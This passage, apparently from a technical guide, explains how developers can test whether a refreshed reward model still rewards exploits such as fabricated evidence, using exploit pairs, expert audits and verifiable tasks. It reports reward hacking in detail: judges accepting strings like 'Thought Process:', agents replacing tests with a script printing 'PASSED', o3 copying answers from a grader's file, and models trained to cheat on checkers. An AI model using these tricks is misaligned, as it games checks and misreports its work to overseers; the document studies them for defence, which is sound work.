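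These drops are small, and the measurement itself may vary by as much. For FsfairX-LLaMA3 before any retraining, He and colleagues report a sycophancy rate of 68.6%, while Liu and colleagues report 74.3%. A different scoring setup or benchmark version might explain the gap. Developers should score the old and new reward models with the same code on the same pairs, and shouldn't compare a new result with a published one.

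Adding exploit pairs to the training data doesn't prevent such side effects. Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned reward models on pairs designed to correct five biases and measured how often each model disagreed with the majority of three human judges. Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with large improvements on vagueness and jargon. But it rose from 40.6% to 44.4% on sycophancy and from 12.6% to 17.3% on list formatting. They attribute this to overcorrection, since the original models had favoured these two features no more often than people did.

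Human judgements on the same pairs help show whether a gap that stays positive reflects the new labelers' own preference, which can depend on who the labelers are. In tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people chose the sycophantic answer about half the time, while AI judges chose it in roughly 75–85% of pairs. A refresh that relied on those AI judges could therefore entrench an exploit that human labelers would have left roughly neutral.

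### Fine-tuning compared with editing the reward head

Liu and colleagues also used their pairs to compare ordinary fine-tuning with their own method, HARVE, as ways to repair a reward model. The fine-tuning data mixed the 157 exploit pairs with either 471 or 785 general comparisons. HARVE changes only the model's final layer.

That layer, the reward head, computes the score as r = w·h, where h is the list of numbers with which the model represents the answer and w is a list of learned weights. HARVE takes the training pairs that the reward model gets wrong and averages the difference between the flawed and sound answers' representations. Scaled to length one, this average is a direction v that stands for the exploit. For a single exploit, the edited weights are

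w_new = w − α(w·v)v.

Moving an answer one unit along v changed its score by w·v before the edit and changes it by (1 − α)(w·v) afterward. With α = 1, the move does not affect the score, and with a larger α, the old bonus becomes a penalty. Liu and colleagues chose α separately for each reward model, with values from 1.10 to 2.50. At 2.50, the penalty is 1.5 times as large as the bonus was. HARVE handles several exploits by removing all of their directions at once.

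For each reward model, the researchers targeted the three or four legal subcategories with the lowest training scores. The table shows gold-preference rates for three of the eight models, with the larger fine-tuning mixture.

| Reward model | Version | Target subcategories | Other subcategories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama-3.2 (3B) | Original | 46.5% | 84.8% |
| | Fine-tuned | 54.3% | 86.3% |
| | Edited | 82.9% | 84.4% |
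| RM-Mistral (7B) | Original | 67.9% | 72.3% |
| | Fine-tuned | 84.5% | 78.6% |
| | Edited | 90.3% | 76.5% |
| InternLM2-reward (20B) | Original | 73.2% | 82.8% |
| | Fine-tuned | 75.4% | 83.1% |
| | Edited | 88.4% | 80.9% |

In the published results, editing raised scores on the target subcategories by an average of about 24 points across all eight models, and fine-tuning raised them by about 7. The paper's text gives a smaller gain for editing, 21.1 points. The paper also says that editing improved the other subcategories for every model, but its table shows declines of 0.4 to 1.9 points for three models.

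The comparison may understate how well fine-tuning can work, because the fine-tuning runs used at most 942 pairs and kept the reward head frozen, while a real refresh may add tens of thousands of labels. But fine-tuning had an advantage on the non-target subcategories, because its training data covered all eight legal subcategories, while HARVE used only the targets.

Editing can also make a reward model worse at other tasks. On the hard part of RM-Bench, a separate benchmark, the edited GRM-Llama-3.2 improved from 53.0% to 56.6% on average, but its maths score fell from 36.2% to 28.9%. The maths score may have fallen because the exploit directions overlap with general features of elaborate writing, so penalising an exploit can also penalise good answers in a similar style.

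### A judge retrained on meaningless answers

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) retrained an AI judge against a much simpler exploit. Their judges compare an answer with a reference answer and output yes or no, so the relevant measure is the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. The researchers found the exploit when a training run collapsed. The policy had learned to answer 94% of questions with only "Thought Process:", and its judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rated about 90% of its answers correct.

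They then submitted ten meaningless strings, such as a colon, a blank space and the word "Solution", as answers to questions from five benchmarks. To make a more resistant judge, they added 20,000 opening sentences from longer solutions, all labelled "no", to an existing set of 160,000 labelled answers. The table compares three versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model.

| Judge | Average false acceptance | Worst string and benchmark |
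|---|---|---|
| No training as a judge | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Trained on the 160,000 answers | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Trained on these and the 20,000 openings | 0.1% | 2.9% |

With the added examples, the judge's agreement with human verdicts was 0.90 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, compared with 0.91 without them. The examples therefore did not make the judge reject everything.

Qwen2.5-72B labelled the original 160,000 answers, and it accepts the ten test strings 67% of the time on average. Zhao and colleagues labelled the new examples by rule instead. If Qwen2.5-72B had labelled them, it would probably have accepted many, and the retraining could have entrenched the exploit.

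None of the ten strings appeared in the training data, but some were close variants of strings that did. "Let's solve this problem step by step", for example, resembles training-set openings such as "To solve the problem, we need to find the mode, median, and average". The punctuation marks are a better test of generalisation, and the retrained judge almost never accepted them. The researchers also searched a large body of text for new strings similar to the known ones. GPT-4o accepted one of these, "Let's do this step by step", on half the problems in a school maths set. The researchers report results for the new strings only on GPT-4o, not on the retrained judges.

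Meaningless strings are also an unusually easy exploit to correct, because they are wrong whatever the question and so can be labeled by rule. Labeling an invented study requires first checking whether it exists.

### Limits of the test

Exploit pairs cover only exploits that someone has described, but automated searches can widen the list. He and colleagues trained a language model to explain why a reward model scored one answer above another. They tested each explanation by adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring one. From 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral, they identified six suspicious preferences, including one for precise uncertainty ranges that make an answer seem more credible. This is close to fabricated evidence, and developers could build pairs for it before any policy learns to use it. However, in their evaluation on this reward model,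 only 43–45% of the proposed explanations correctly predicted how the score would change for both edits, so each one needs checking.

Edited flaws may also differ from the flaws a policy produces. Bharadwaj and colleagues acknowledge that their edits may not cover the full range of natural wording. Training against a reward model gives a policy thousands of chances to find wording that scores well, while an editor works without seeing the scores. Developers can therefore build some pairs by taking fabricated answers from the current policy and having an expert replace the invented evidence with real evidence. If the gold-preference rate is much lower on these pairs than on the edited ones, the edited flaws are too easy to detect.

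Finally, the gold-preference rate measures how a reward model scores a fixed set of answers. Liu and colleagues didn't train any policy against their edited reward models, so their results don't show whether a policy would stop using the exploits or find new ones after retraining.

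## Auditing a held-out sample with experts

An expert audit examines what the policies themselves write, whereas exploit pairs test the reward model on constructed answers. Subject experts carefully check a sample of outputs and record how often each policy uses the exploit. This is slow and expensive, but the experts did not produce the training labels, so they have a fair chance of catching an exploit that fooled the labelers.

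### How to run the audit

The main comparison is between the policy whose behaviour prompted the refresh and a policy trained against the refreshed reward model. To check the removal threshold, developers also need outputs from the checkpoint they saved before the exploit spread. All three policies answer the same random sample of the reserved prompts.

A script then removes anything that identifies the policy and gives each expert a mix of both policies' outputs in random order. The random order guards against the effects of fatigue as well as bias. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reports that annotators' attention faded over long sessions in a pilot on checking claims in AI-written research reports. An expert who read all of the old policy's outputs first would catch more of its faults than of the new policy's, and the refresh would look more successful than it was. Length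 and formatting may still reveal the policy, so it is worth asking experts at the end to guess which policy wrote each output.

For the running example, experts need access to journals, a generous time limit, and an instruction to open every cited source and compare it with the claim. They should record correctness and the exploit separately, because an answer can reach the right conclusion and still cite an invented study, and a policy could stop inventing studies but give more wrong answers. The form should also distinguish invented sources from real ones that are cited with wrong details or don't support the claim. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026) examined 641 references from mid-2025 models and found few fabrications but many mismatches. If the form recorded only whether sources exist, a refresh that moved a policy from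 fabrications to mismatches would look like a success. The form can end with an open question about whether anything else seemed wrong, so that developers can count and follow up vague warnings like the one from GPT-4o's testers.

At least two experts judge each output without seeing each other's verdicts. A third expert settles disagreements, and the developer keeps the original verdicts. Contested outputs stay in the audit because they are the ones in which the exploit is hardest to recognise. *MentalHospital* (2026) collected three expert ratings per item and kept only the items with unanimous ratings, but it was building a reference set to test an automatic evaluator, where that filter makes sense.

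### What makes experts independent of the labelers

Expertise alone does not protect against fabricated evidence. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, studied 100 fabricated citations in papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. GPTZero, which makes AI-detection tools, found them in 53 of the 4,841 accepted papers it scanned. Three to five expert reviewers had approved each paper, including one that cited an article by "John Smith and Jane Doe". The scan left out rejected papers, so nobody knows how many fabrications reviewers caught. The reviewers' job was to assess the research, and Ansari concludes that peer review does not include effective citation checking.

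New auditors given the same time limit, tools and instructions as the labelers would probably repeat their mistakes. The instructions also need to be specific. By Ansari's classification, 33 of the 100 citations had a working link or identifier that led to an unrelated paper, which was the main fault in four of them and a secondary fault in 29. An expert who only clicks the link may well accept these citations, but comparing the authors and title will reveal the mismatch.

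Experts miss many errors even when they have time and sources. Huang and colleagues recruited PhD students to check claims in research reports on questions the students had proposed, in areas where they had published. The claims included 143 with known answers, and 120 of those contained planted errors such as misattributed citations. The students knew that there were hidden tests and that full pay depended on passing them. They still judged only 60.8% of the known-answer claims correctly, despite reporting high confidence. Only 23 of these claims were true, so at least 33 of the students' 56 mistakes were on claims with planted errors.

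The researchers then had AI verifiers search the literature and challenge the experts' verdicts with evidence. The experts decided whether each challenge was better supported than their own reasoning. After three rounds with increasingly strong verifiers, their accuracy was 90.9%. Some of the gain may have come from looking at the same claims again. In the first round, the verifier was right on 40 of the 56 claims that the experts had got wrong, and the experts corrected 32 of these. They also abandoned four correct verdicts after the verifier challenged them. They corrected none of the other 16 claims, which the verifier had also got wrong.

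A challenge round is a useful addition to an audit if experts record their own verdicts first and the verifier is not the AI judge that labelled the refresh data. Adding several AI verifiers may help less than it seems, because they may make the same criticisms. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) compared human and AI reviews of 82 scientific papers. Pairs of AI reviewers made the same criticism in 21% of the comparisons between their reviews, compared with 3% for pairs of human reviewers.

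Agreement between experts is weak evidence that they don't share a blind spot. In their pilot, Huang and colleagues found that a second annotator with a slightly different specialty often deferred to the first, which raised agreement without making the verdicts more accurate. Items with known answers test for shared blind spots more directly, and they made up a quarter of each batch in the main study. An audit of fabricated evidence can take such items from the exploit pairs described earlier.

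### How many outputs to audit

If a policy fabricates evidence in a fraction q of its outputs, the chance that experts find no fabrication in n outputs is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for q gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n. A clean audit of 300 outputs is therefore consistent with a policy that fabricates evidence in about 1% of its outputs.

Comparing two policies takes more care. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from rate p₁ to rate p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each policy needs about

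n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

outputs. For a fall from 20% to 10%, this gives about 200 outputs per policy. For a fall from 4% to 2%, it gives about 1,140, even though the rate has halved in both cases. The formula treats the two samples as unrelated. If both policies answer the same prompts and tend to fabricate on the same ones, fewer outputs are enough. In the extreme case where the retrained policy fabricates only on prompts where the old one did, about 70 prompts would reveal the fall from 20% to 10%.

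An audit of a few hundred outputs is too small to apply the 2-point removal threshold suggested earlier. With 300 outputs per policy and exploit rates near 10%, the 95% interval for the difference extends almost 5 points either way. Developers who need that precision can use a smaller number of expert verdicts to correct a large number of cheap ones.

These figures also assume that experts never make mistakes. If they catch only 60% of fabrications, finding none in 300 outputs gives an upper bound of 1.7% on the fabrication rate, because the audit directly bounds only the rate of fabrications they would notice. Mistakes also shrink the measured difference between policies. The table shows the sample needed to detect a true fall from 20% to 10%.

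| Fabrications that experts catch | Sound answers they wrongly flag | Outputs per policy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | about 200 |
| 60% | 0% | about 350 |
| 60% | 5% | about 590 |

A larger sample helps only if experts are equally good at spotting both policies' fabrications. Suppose both policies fabricate in 20% of answers, but experts catch 80% of the old policy's fabrications and only 40% of the retrained policy's. The measured rate falls from 16% to 8%, so the exploit appears to have halved even though the true rate is the same. This is a realistic worry, since Wen and colleagues found that RLHF can make wrong answers more convincing. The known-answer items should therefore include fabrications in each policy's own style, so that developers can estimate the detection rate for each policy separately.

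### Sampling more heavily where the exploit is likely

When an exploit is rare, most of a random sample goes on outputs that don't contain it. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest handles the same problem with content that breaks its rules. A classifier gives each item a suspicion score s, and the item's chance of selection is proportional to

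s^γ + ε,

where γ controls how closely the sampling follows the score and ε is a small number that gives every item some chance. Pinterest also multiplies this by the item's number of views, which an audit can leave out if each output counts once.

The estimate must then correct for the uneven sampling by weighting each sampled output in proportion to 1/p, where p is its chance of selection. An output that was ten times more likely to be sampled than another counts a tenth as much. The classifier's scores are used only to choose which outputs the experts review, not to judge those outputs.

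Suppose a policy has written 20,000 answers, of which 200 contain fabricated evidence. A classifier flags 1,000 answers, including 160 of the fabricated ones, and misses the other 40. A random sample of 300 answers would contain about three fabrications. Experts could instead judge 90 flagged answers and 210 unflagged ones, drawn at random from each group. This sample would contain around 15 fabrications. If the experts count each flagged answer as about 11 answers and each unflagged one as about 90, they can estimate the overall rate as precisely as they could with a random sample of about 780.

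In production, Dobi and colleagues found that using the classifier's scores to choose the sample raised its share of violations by a factor of 6 to 11, depending on the type of content. The gain in precision is usually smaller. In their simulation with 10,000 labels and a violation rate of 0.5%, setting γ to 1 made the confidence interval about 46% narrower, which would otherwise take about 3.4 times as many labels. Setting γ to 4 made the interval 2.9 times wider than at γ = 1, because sampling then follows the scores so closely that low-scoring items rarely enter the sample, and the estimate swings widely when one does.

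The example sample includes 210 unflagged answers out of 300 because the classifier has blind spots. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) reports that a citation checker passed six fabricated references as verified, all with titles that closely matched those of real papers. An audit of only flagged answers would miss such cases. The retrained policy might even have learned to produce more of them, if the labelers also judged references mainly by their titles. Weighted sampling does little to rule this out, because even if experts find no fabrications in the 210 unflagged answers, up to 1.4% of all unflagged answers could still contain one.

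False positives matter more when the exploit is rare. Dobi and colleagues point out that if 0.1% of items are violations and the labeler wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of the apparent violations are false. So when experts report only a few fabrications, someone should recheck each one before the developer calculates a rate.

### How well experts agree

Raw agreement rates can overstate how well experts agree. Kim and colleagues had 45 scientists judge individual criticisms from the human and AI reviews. On 908 criticisms that two scientists rated independently, they agreed 85.8% of the time about whether the criticism was correct. But Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.28. The scientists rated most criticisms correct, so random ratings at the same rates would have agreed about 80% of the time. An alternative measure, Gwet's AC1, gave 0.82, and Kim and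 colleagues prefer it because kappa is known to drop when nearly all items fall in one category.

Agreement about the rare category matters most in an audit. If the two scientists in each pair called equally many criticisms incorrect, these figures imply that when one called a criticism incorrect, the other agreed only about 36% of the time. Similarly, if fabrication is uncommon in an audit, experts could agree on most answers but rarely on which ones are fabricated. Developers should therefore report how often one expert confirmed the other's judgment that an answer was fabricated. Raw agreement figures, such as the 83–92% that *MiraMind* (2025) gives for two evaluators of AI reasoning about mental health, don't show this.

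Physicians disagree at a similar rate. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed a medical benchmark in which physicians judged whether AI answers met set criteria. They disagreed on 22.5% of 29,511 cases. The rate was 28.0% when the question lacked context or was ambiguously worded, and 13.2% when there was no such uncertainty. It was 13.4% when the information was complete but the medical question itself was unsettled, so difficult medicine did not seem to be the cause. Giving experts the full context is an easy improvement, although missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. In 94% of cases there were only two graders, so nearly every disagreement was a tie. An audit therefore needs a third expert available to break ties.

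The most discouraging results come from mental health. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses on eight five-point scales. They used a shared rubric, spent 90 minutes calibrating their ratings together, and did not know which model had written each response. Reliability was measured with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in the ratings that reflects real differences between responses. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the scales, and values below 0.40 conventionally count as poor. The psychiatrists disagreed most about responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, and least about responses on ADHD.

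Reliability was lowest for ratings of whether a response made the limits of an AI system clear. One psychiatrist gave 92% of responses a 2 because they did not explicitly remind the user that they came from an AI. Another thought it was enough for a response to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. Of the 170 responses that the second psychiatrist gave a 4, the first gave 163 a 2. Adding raters would not fix this, because it would only produce a more precise average of incompatible standards. Longer training may not fix it either. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) cites earlier studies of counselling in which raters trained for 39–40 hours and still reached only fair reliability on some scales. However, there were only three psychiatrists, and if the responses were all of similar quality, that alone would lower the measured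 reliability.

Narrower questions can produce much higher agreement. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), which reviews how researchers report agreement, gives the example of WebArena Verified, an audited test set of 812 tasks for AI agents that use websites. One annotator judged whether each task was ambiguous and correctly categorised, a second verified the work blind, and their kappa was 0.83. Asking whether a study exists is closer to that kind of question than to rating empathy, so experts should agree fairly well about invented sources. They will probably agree less about whether a real source supports a claim, and less still about whether an answer is good overall.

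Low agreement limits what developers can conclude from an audit. They can calculate each policy's exploit rate twice, once counting outputs that either expert flagged and once counting only those that both flagged. If both rates fall after the refresh, the result does not depend on how the third expert settles disputes, but it does if one rate falls and the other rises. If 1% of the retrained policy's outputs are flagged by both experts and 15% by at least one, the audit can't establish that the rate is below 2% until someone resolves the disputed cases by checking facts. When experts disagree about standards, as the psychiatrists did, checking facts can't settle the dispute. The developer then has to narrow the definition of the exploit or accept that the audit is inconclusive.

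Experts can also agree more about one policy's responses than another's. When the psychiatrists rated AI limits, they disagreed most about responses from GPT-5, which suggests that reliability measured on one model's outputs may not carry over to another's.

### What an audit costs

Several recent datasets show how long expert judgements take. In *LexPilot* (2026) and *KoBLEX* (2025), legal experts reviewed questions or answers, and in *ORCA* (2026), data scientists verified translations of code. The times per item below are the reported totals divided by the number of items, except for *ORCA*, which reports times per item directly.

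| Dataset | Task | Expert time per item |
|---|---|---|
| *LexPilot* | Decide whether a request for legal advice is complete | about 1 minute |
| *KoBLEX* | Revise or evaluate a legal question and answer | about 2 minutes |
| Kim and colleagues | Judge one criticism of a scientific paper | about 7 minutes |
| *ORCA* | Verify translated code | 15 minutes for a small task, 1 hour for a project |
| Huang and colleagues | Check one claim in a research report, over all rounds | about 25 minutes |

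*LexPilot* paid about $15 an hour, *ORCA* paid $24, and *KoBLEX* and *DeepFact* both paid $30. These rates reflect student and regional wages, and practising doctors or lawyers in rich countries would probably charge several times more.

Huang and colleagues, whose work is closest to the running example, spent over 400 expert-hours on 944 claims from 20 reports. If two experts each spent 25 minutes per output on 300 outputs from each of two policies, and a third settled disputes on 14% of them, the audit would take about 535 hours and cost $16,000 at $30 an hour. An audit able to detect a fall from 4% to 2% would take around 2,000 hours and cost $61,000. Both estimates assume one difficult claim per output. Fully checking an answer with five such claims could take five times as long, while only confirming that its sources exist would be much quicker.

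Challenge rounds add relatively little expert time, because experts revisit only the claims on which the verifier disagrees with them. In *DeepFact*, the three rounds took about 35% of total expert time. If experts had resolved only a random three quarters of the disagreements in each round, accuracy would still have reached 89.5%. The researchers' own verifier cost about $1.16 per claim when it ran on GPT-4.1. At that rate, checking one claim from each of 600 outputs would cost roughly $700.

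### Which prompts and exploits it leaves out

A sample of 300 prompts represents common requests well but can miss rare ones. If a policy fabricates evidence only on a type of question that makes up 0.2% of prompts, the sample has a 55% chance of containing no such question. Developers who suspect a topic can sample it separately and reweight the results, but that doesn't help with topics nobody suspects.

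The experts' specialties narrow the coverage further. In the *DeepFact* pilot, a researcher who specialised in reinforcement learning for language models was slower and made more errors on a report about retrieval, a neighbouring topic. The main study avoided this by letting experts write their own questions and choose the reports they felt most confident about. Experts auditing a random sample of prompts can't choose in this way. With ten experts, many prompts will fall outside everyone's field. Developers should report how many prompts they excluded for this reason, because the measured exploit rate applies only to the rest.

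Some exploits are also visible only across many outputs. One goblin metaphor in a ChatGPT answer is harmless, and so is one counselling reply that opens with "Okay", but an expert judging shuffled outputs from several policies may never notice that one policy keeps repeating them. After an expert has judged the outputs individually, developers can show them fifty from the same policy together and ask what they have in common. Experts will also struggle to judge evidence that no public source can confirm or refute, such as an invented private conversation or unpublished dataset. If the audit form has no "cannot verify" option, some experts will mark these answers as sound, and a policy that has switched to uncheckable evidence will look as if it has stopped fabricating.

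## Checking answers on tasks a program can verify

A program can check some answers without a labeler by running code against unit tests, comparing a maths answer with a known one, or checking a formal proof. Many training mixes already contain such tasks alongside open-ended ones like writing and advice, so developers can get thousands of trusted labels cheaply. This check covers many more answers than an expert audit and costs much less per answer, but it covers fewer kinds of task, and the checking programs also make mistakes.

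### Scoring the same answers twice

Developers reserve a set of verifiable tasks and have the old and new policies answer each task several times. For every answer, they record the reward model's score and whether the answer passes the checker. If the new policy has a higher average score but about the same pass rate, it may have learned to make wrong answers look right. In the running example, a policy that invents studies might also invent test results to support a broken program.

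Suppose half of each policy's answers pass. With all scores on one scale, the results might look like this:

| Reward model and answers | Average score, passing answers | Average score, failing answers | Difference | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, old policy | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Old model, new policy | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.20 |
| Refreshed model (exploit entrenched), new policy | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.05 |
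| Refreshed model (exploit corrected), new policy | 1.2 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.65 |

Under the old reward model, the average score rises by 0.70 even though no more answers are correct, and wrong answers account for 0.55 of the rise. The difference between the scores of passing and failing answers is more informative than the overall average. If the new policy had only learned to explain itself more clearly, its right and wrong answers would probably both have scored higher, and the difference would have stayed near 1.0. Developers can also count how often a passing answer outscores a failing answer to the same task, which lets them compare two reward models without putting their scores on one scale.

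This count needs tasks of medium difficulty, because a task provides a comparison only if the policy gives at least one right and one wrong answer. With eight answers per task, that happens on 99% of tasks if the policy passes half the time, but on only 22% if it passes 97% of the time.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes experiments with a similar design. An AI judge supplied the rewards for training Qwen3 8B on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, and the real unit tests only measured the policy's progress and the judge's accuracy. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) review 58 studies of checker errors and recommend tracking an independent reward of this kind alongside the training reward.

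Their review also shows why the trend in the discrepancy matters more than its size at any one time. In a logic experiment by Helff and colleagues, the policy was learning an exploit, and the training reward and the true score began to separate around step 250. By step 500 they were 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. In an experiment by Zhang, weak unit tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but accuracy on held-out tests hardly differed. The weak tests accepted some bad programs throughout, and the policy did not learn to write more of them over 800 steps.

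### Keeping the checker out of the reward and the refresh data

The checker's verdicts are useful as evidence only if nothing was trained on them. Once they enter the reward, the policy can learn to exploit the checker's mistakes. Gupta and Joshi describe an arithmetic experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which the checker also accepted any answer containing the word "python". The policy learned to exploit this flaw, so the checker would have given it high scores, but its true accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when the checker didn't have the flaw.

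If the developer includes the checker's verdicts in the refresh data, the reward model learns to match them on code and maths. Its agreement with the checker on those tasks then improves whether or not it still favours fabricated evidence elsewhere, so the developer can't use that improvement to tell what effect the new labels from people or AI judges had.

But verified labels are good training data, so leaving them all out would be wasteful. A reasonable compromise is to divide the verifiable tasks by type. Developers might train on algebra and Python problems and test on database queries and statistics questions, with separately written checkers. If they trained on some Python problems and tested on the rest, the reward model could still have learned the quirks of the checker used for both.

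### Pairing an exploitable checker with a secure one

An ordinary checker can show that an answer is wrong but not that the policy used a particular exploit. To detect the exploit, researchers build tasks with two checkers, one of which has a deliberate flaw. An answer that passes the flawed checker but fails the secure one probably exploits the flaw.

*Investigating reward hacking*, from the research group EleutherAI, describes a testbed of this kind called djinn. It has about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, each with its own exploitable checker, plus a secure checker. Some exploits are as simple as inserting a certain string in a comment. In a harder one, the checker computes the expected output from the same inputs it passes to the submitted program, so the program can change the inputs to a case with a known answer. The problem descriptions contain hints, disguised as specifications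 or error messages, that make it possible to work out each exploit. EleutherAI measures exploitation by the reward gap, the reward from the exploitable checker minus the reward from the secure one.

A reward gap can also come from ordinary bugs. If the exploitable checker tests too few cases, a genuine attempt with a bug can pass it but fail the secure checker. EleutherAI found that many of the apparent exploits in its training runs were bugs of this kind. Developers should read a sample of the answers that pass only the exploitable checker before counting them as exploits.

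EleutherAI first trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on these problems. Unless prompted to look for exploits, the models learned to use them very slowly or not at all. In one run, the reward gap grew about five times more slowly than the reward. EleutherAI then fine-tuned models on examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13. When told to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, each found about 35%. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS used about 25% and Qwen fewer than 5%.

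Later experiments produced much more exploitation. The model card for *qwen3-8b-djinnsdf-dolci*, a model built in August 2026, describes a Qwen3-8B that EleutherAI first trained on documents about how djinn's checkers can be exploited. Even when asked to cheat, it used an exploit in only 2.1% of attempts, compared with 0.9% for the ordinary model. After a few dozen steps of reinforcement learning on problems rich in the three exploit types it already favoured, it used exploits in almost every attempt. Training on mixes where those types were scarce did not have this effect. Yudelson and Ivanov found that two larger models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, reliably learned to cheat on a varied set of coding tasks and then cheated on structurally different ones.

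These results give someone checking a refresh reason to distrust a clean reward gap from one model family, a short run or a mix with few exploitable tasks. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler testbed in which a model can either solve a number puzzle or tamper with the program that tests its solution. Gupta and Joshi report that two of six models first trained on another model's outputs, 1.2% of which contained cheating, began to cheat within 100 steps.

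In all these experiments, the rewards came from checkers and nobody refreshed a reward model, but the same tasks can test a refreshed one. Developers can collect answers that pass only the exploitable checker, discard those that fail the other checker because of honest bugs, and compare the reward model's scores for the rest with its scores for answers that pass both checkers. If the exploiting answers score higher, the model still rewards the exploit. Both kinds of answer come from the policy's own outputs, so nobody has to write the pairs by hand, but the answers in each pair may differ in other ways too.

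A secure checker that looks only at the final answer can still miss an exploit that leads to the right answer. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave AI agents tasks such as finding certain entries in a large log file. One run of OpenAI's o3 found a file meant only for the grading program and copied the correct answers from it. Thaman therefore scores correctness and exploit use separately, using a log of every command and file access to score exploit use.

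### How checker errors distort the comparison

Let q be the share of answers that are really correct, a the share of wrong answers that the checker passes, and b the share of correct answers that it fails. Then

measured pass rate = a + (1 − a − b)q.

If the error rates a and b stay the same and add up to less than 1, the measured change is smaller than the real one but in the same direction. With a = 10% and b = 20%, a real improvement of 10 points is measured as 7 points.

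As with expert auditors, the serious problem is an error rate that differs between the two policies. Suppose true accuracy stays at 50% and the share of correct programs that fail the tests (b) stays at 20%, but the new policy has learned a style of program that passes weak tests even when it is wrong. The share of incorrect programs that pass (a) rises from 10% to 30%, and the measured pass rate rises from 45% to 55%. Reward and pass rate now rise together, so the warning sign disappears even though accuracy has not improved.

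The opposite error can lead a developer to mistake a real improvement for an exploit. Suppose true accuracy rises from 50% to 60%, but b, the share of correct answers the checker rejects, rises from 5% to 20% because the new policy formats its answers differently. With a at zero, the measured rate rises only from 47.5% to 48%.

Gupta and Joshi cite evidence that such shifts happen. The share of wrong answers that one AI judge accepted rose from 32% to 83% as the model writing the answers became stronger. The judge had no reference answers, and the experiment involved no reinforcement learning. It is less clear whether programs with reference answers deteriorate in the same way.

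### Wrong solutions that pass

Unit tests cover only the cases that somebody thought to include. In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) tested how often these gaps can be exploited. They took 1,860 tasks from five public benchmarks for agents that use the command line, and told three leading models to look for ways to pass without doing the task as intended. After more than 40,000 attempts and a second, more thorough round, they confirmed exploits in 331 tasks, about 18%. The rate ranged from 12.9% to 24.0% across the benchmarks.

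These figures measure how many checkers can be beaten, not how often a policy will beat them unprompted. They are still high for tasks that developers use as a source of truth. In 62% of the successful exploit runs, the submitted solution passed every test but contained no real logic. The flaws were specific to each task, so no single repair to the testing software would remove them all.

Bercovich and colleagues then had GPT-5.4 look for cheating in the records of these runs. At a setting that wrongly flagged 5% of honest runs, it caught 82% of exploits when it could read the agents' reasoning and 44% when it could see only their actions. An AI reviewer can therefore help find bad passes, but developers can't rely on it to find them all.

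An agent that can change its surroundings can pass even good tests without solving the task. In the original SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of real software problems, the tests ran in the same environment the agent had used. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent could replace the Python program with a script that prints "PASSED" and receive full marks. With internet access, one leading model also copied published solutions on 351 of the tasks it passed. When the researchers blocked GitHub, which hosts the code, the model still passed only 237 of those tasks. The revised benchmark blocks all network connections except the one to the model and runs each solution in a clean environment.

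A proof checker such as Lean verifies every step of a formal proof, but it can confirm only that the proof establishes the statement as written. Gupta and Joshi report an audit of five Lean benchmarks that produced 4,833 findings, including some statements that were trivially true and others that nobody could prove. Someone still has to check that the formal statement means the same as the original problem.

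### Correct solutions that fail

OpenAI found the reverse error in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems that experts had already screened for unfair tests. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and that 59.4% of these problems had serious flaws. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that the problem never specified. For example, one test imported a function called "get_annotation", so it failed any solution that used a different name. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features missing from the description.

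The 138 problems were the ones most likely to have flaws, so 59.4% is not the rate for the whole benchmark. If all the others were sound, the rate would be about 16%.

A model can also pass such tests from memory. OpenAI showed that models from three companies could reproduce details of certain problems or their official solutions, and a model that has memorized a solution can produce the function name the tests require. This may matter less for a refresh than for a leaderboard, since both policies usually share the same pretraining and will have memorized the same solutions. But some passes still give no evidence of problem-solving.

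OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement in February 2026 and withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated review supervised by researchers judged 200 of the 731 tasks to be broken, while a separate review by engineers found 249. Some tests rejected good solutions, and others accepted bad ones. The engineers judged incomplete tests, which let bad solutions pass, to be the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, but the automated review did so in only 4.1%. Automated screening may therefore miss many of the flaws that would hide an exploit.

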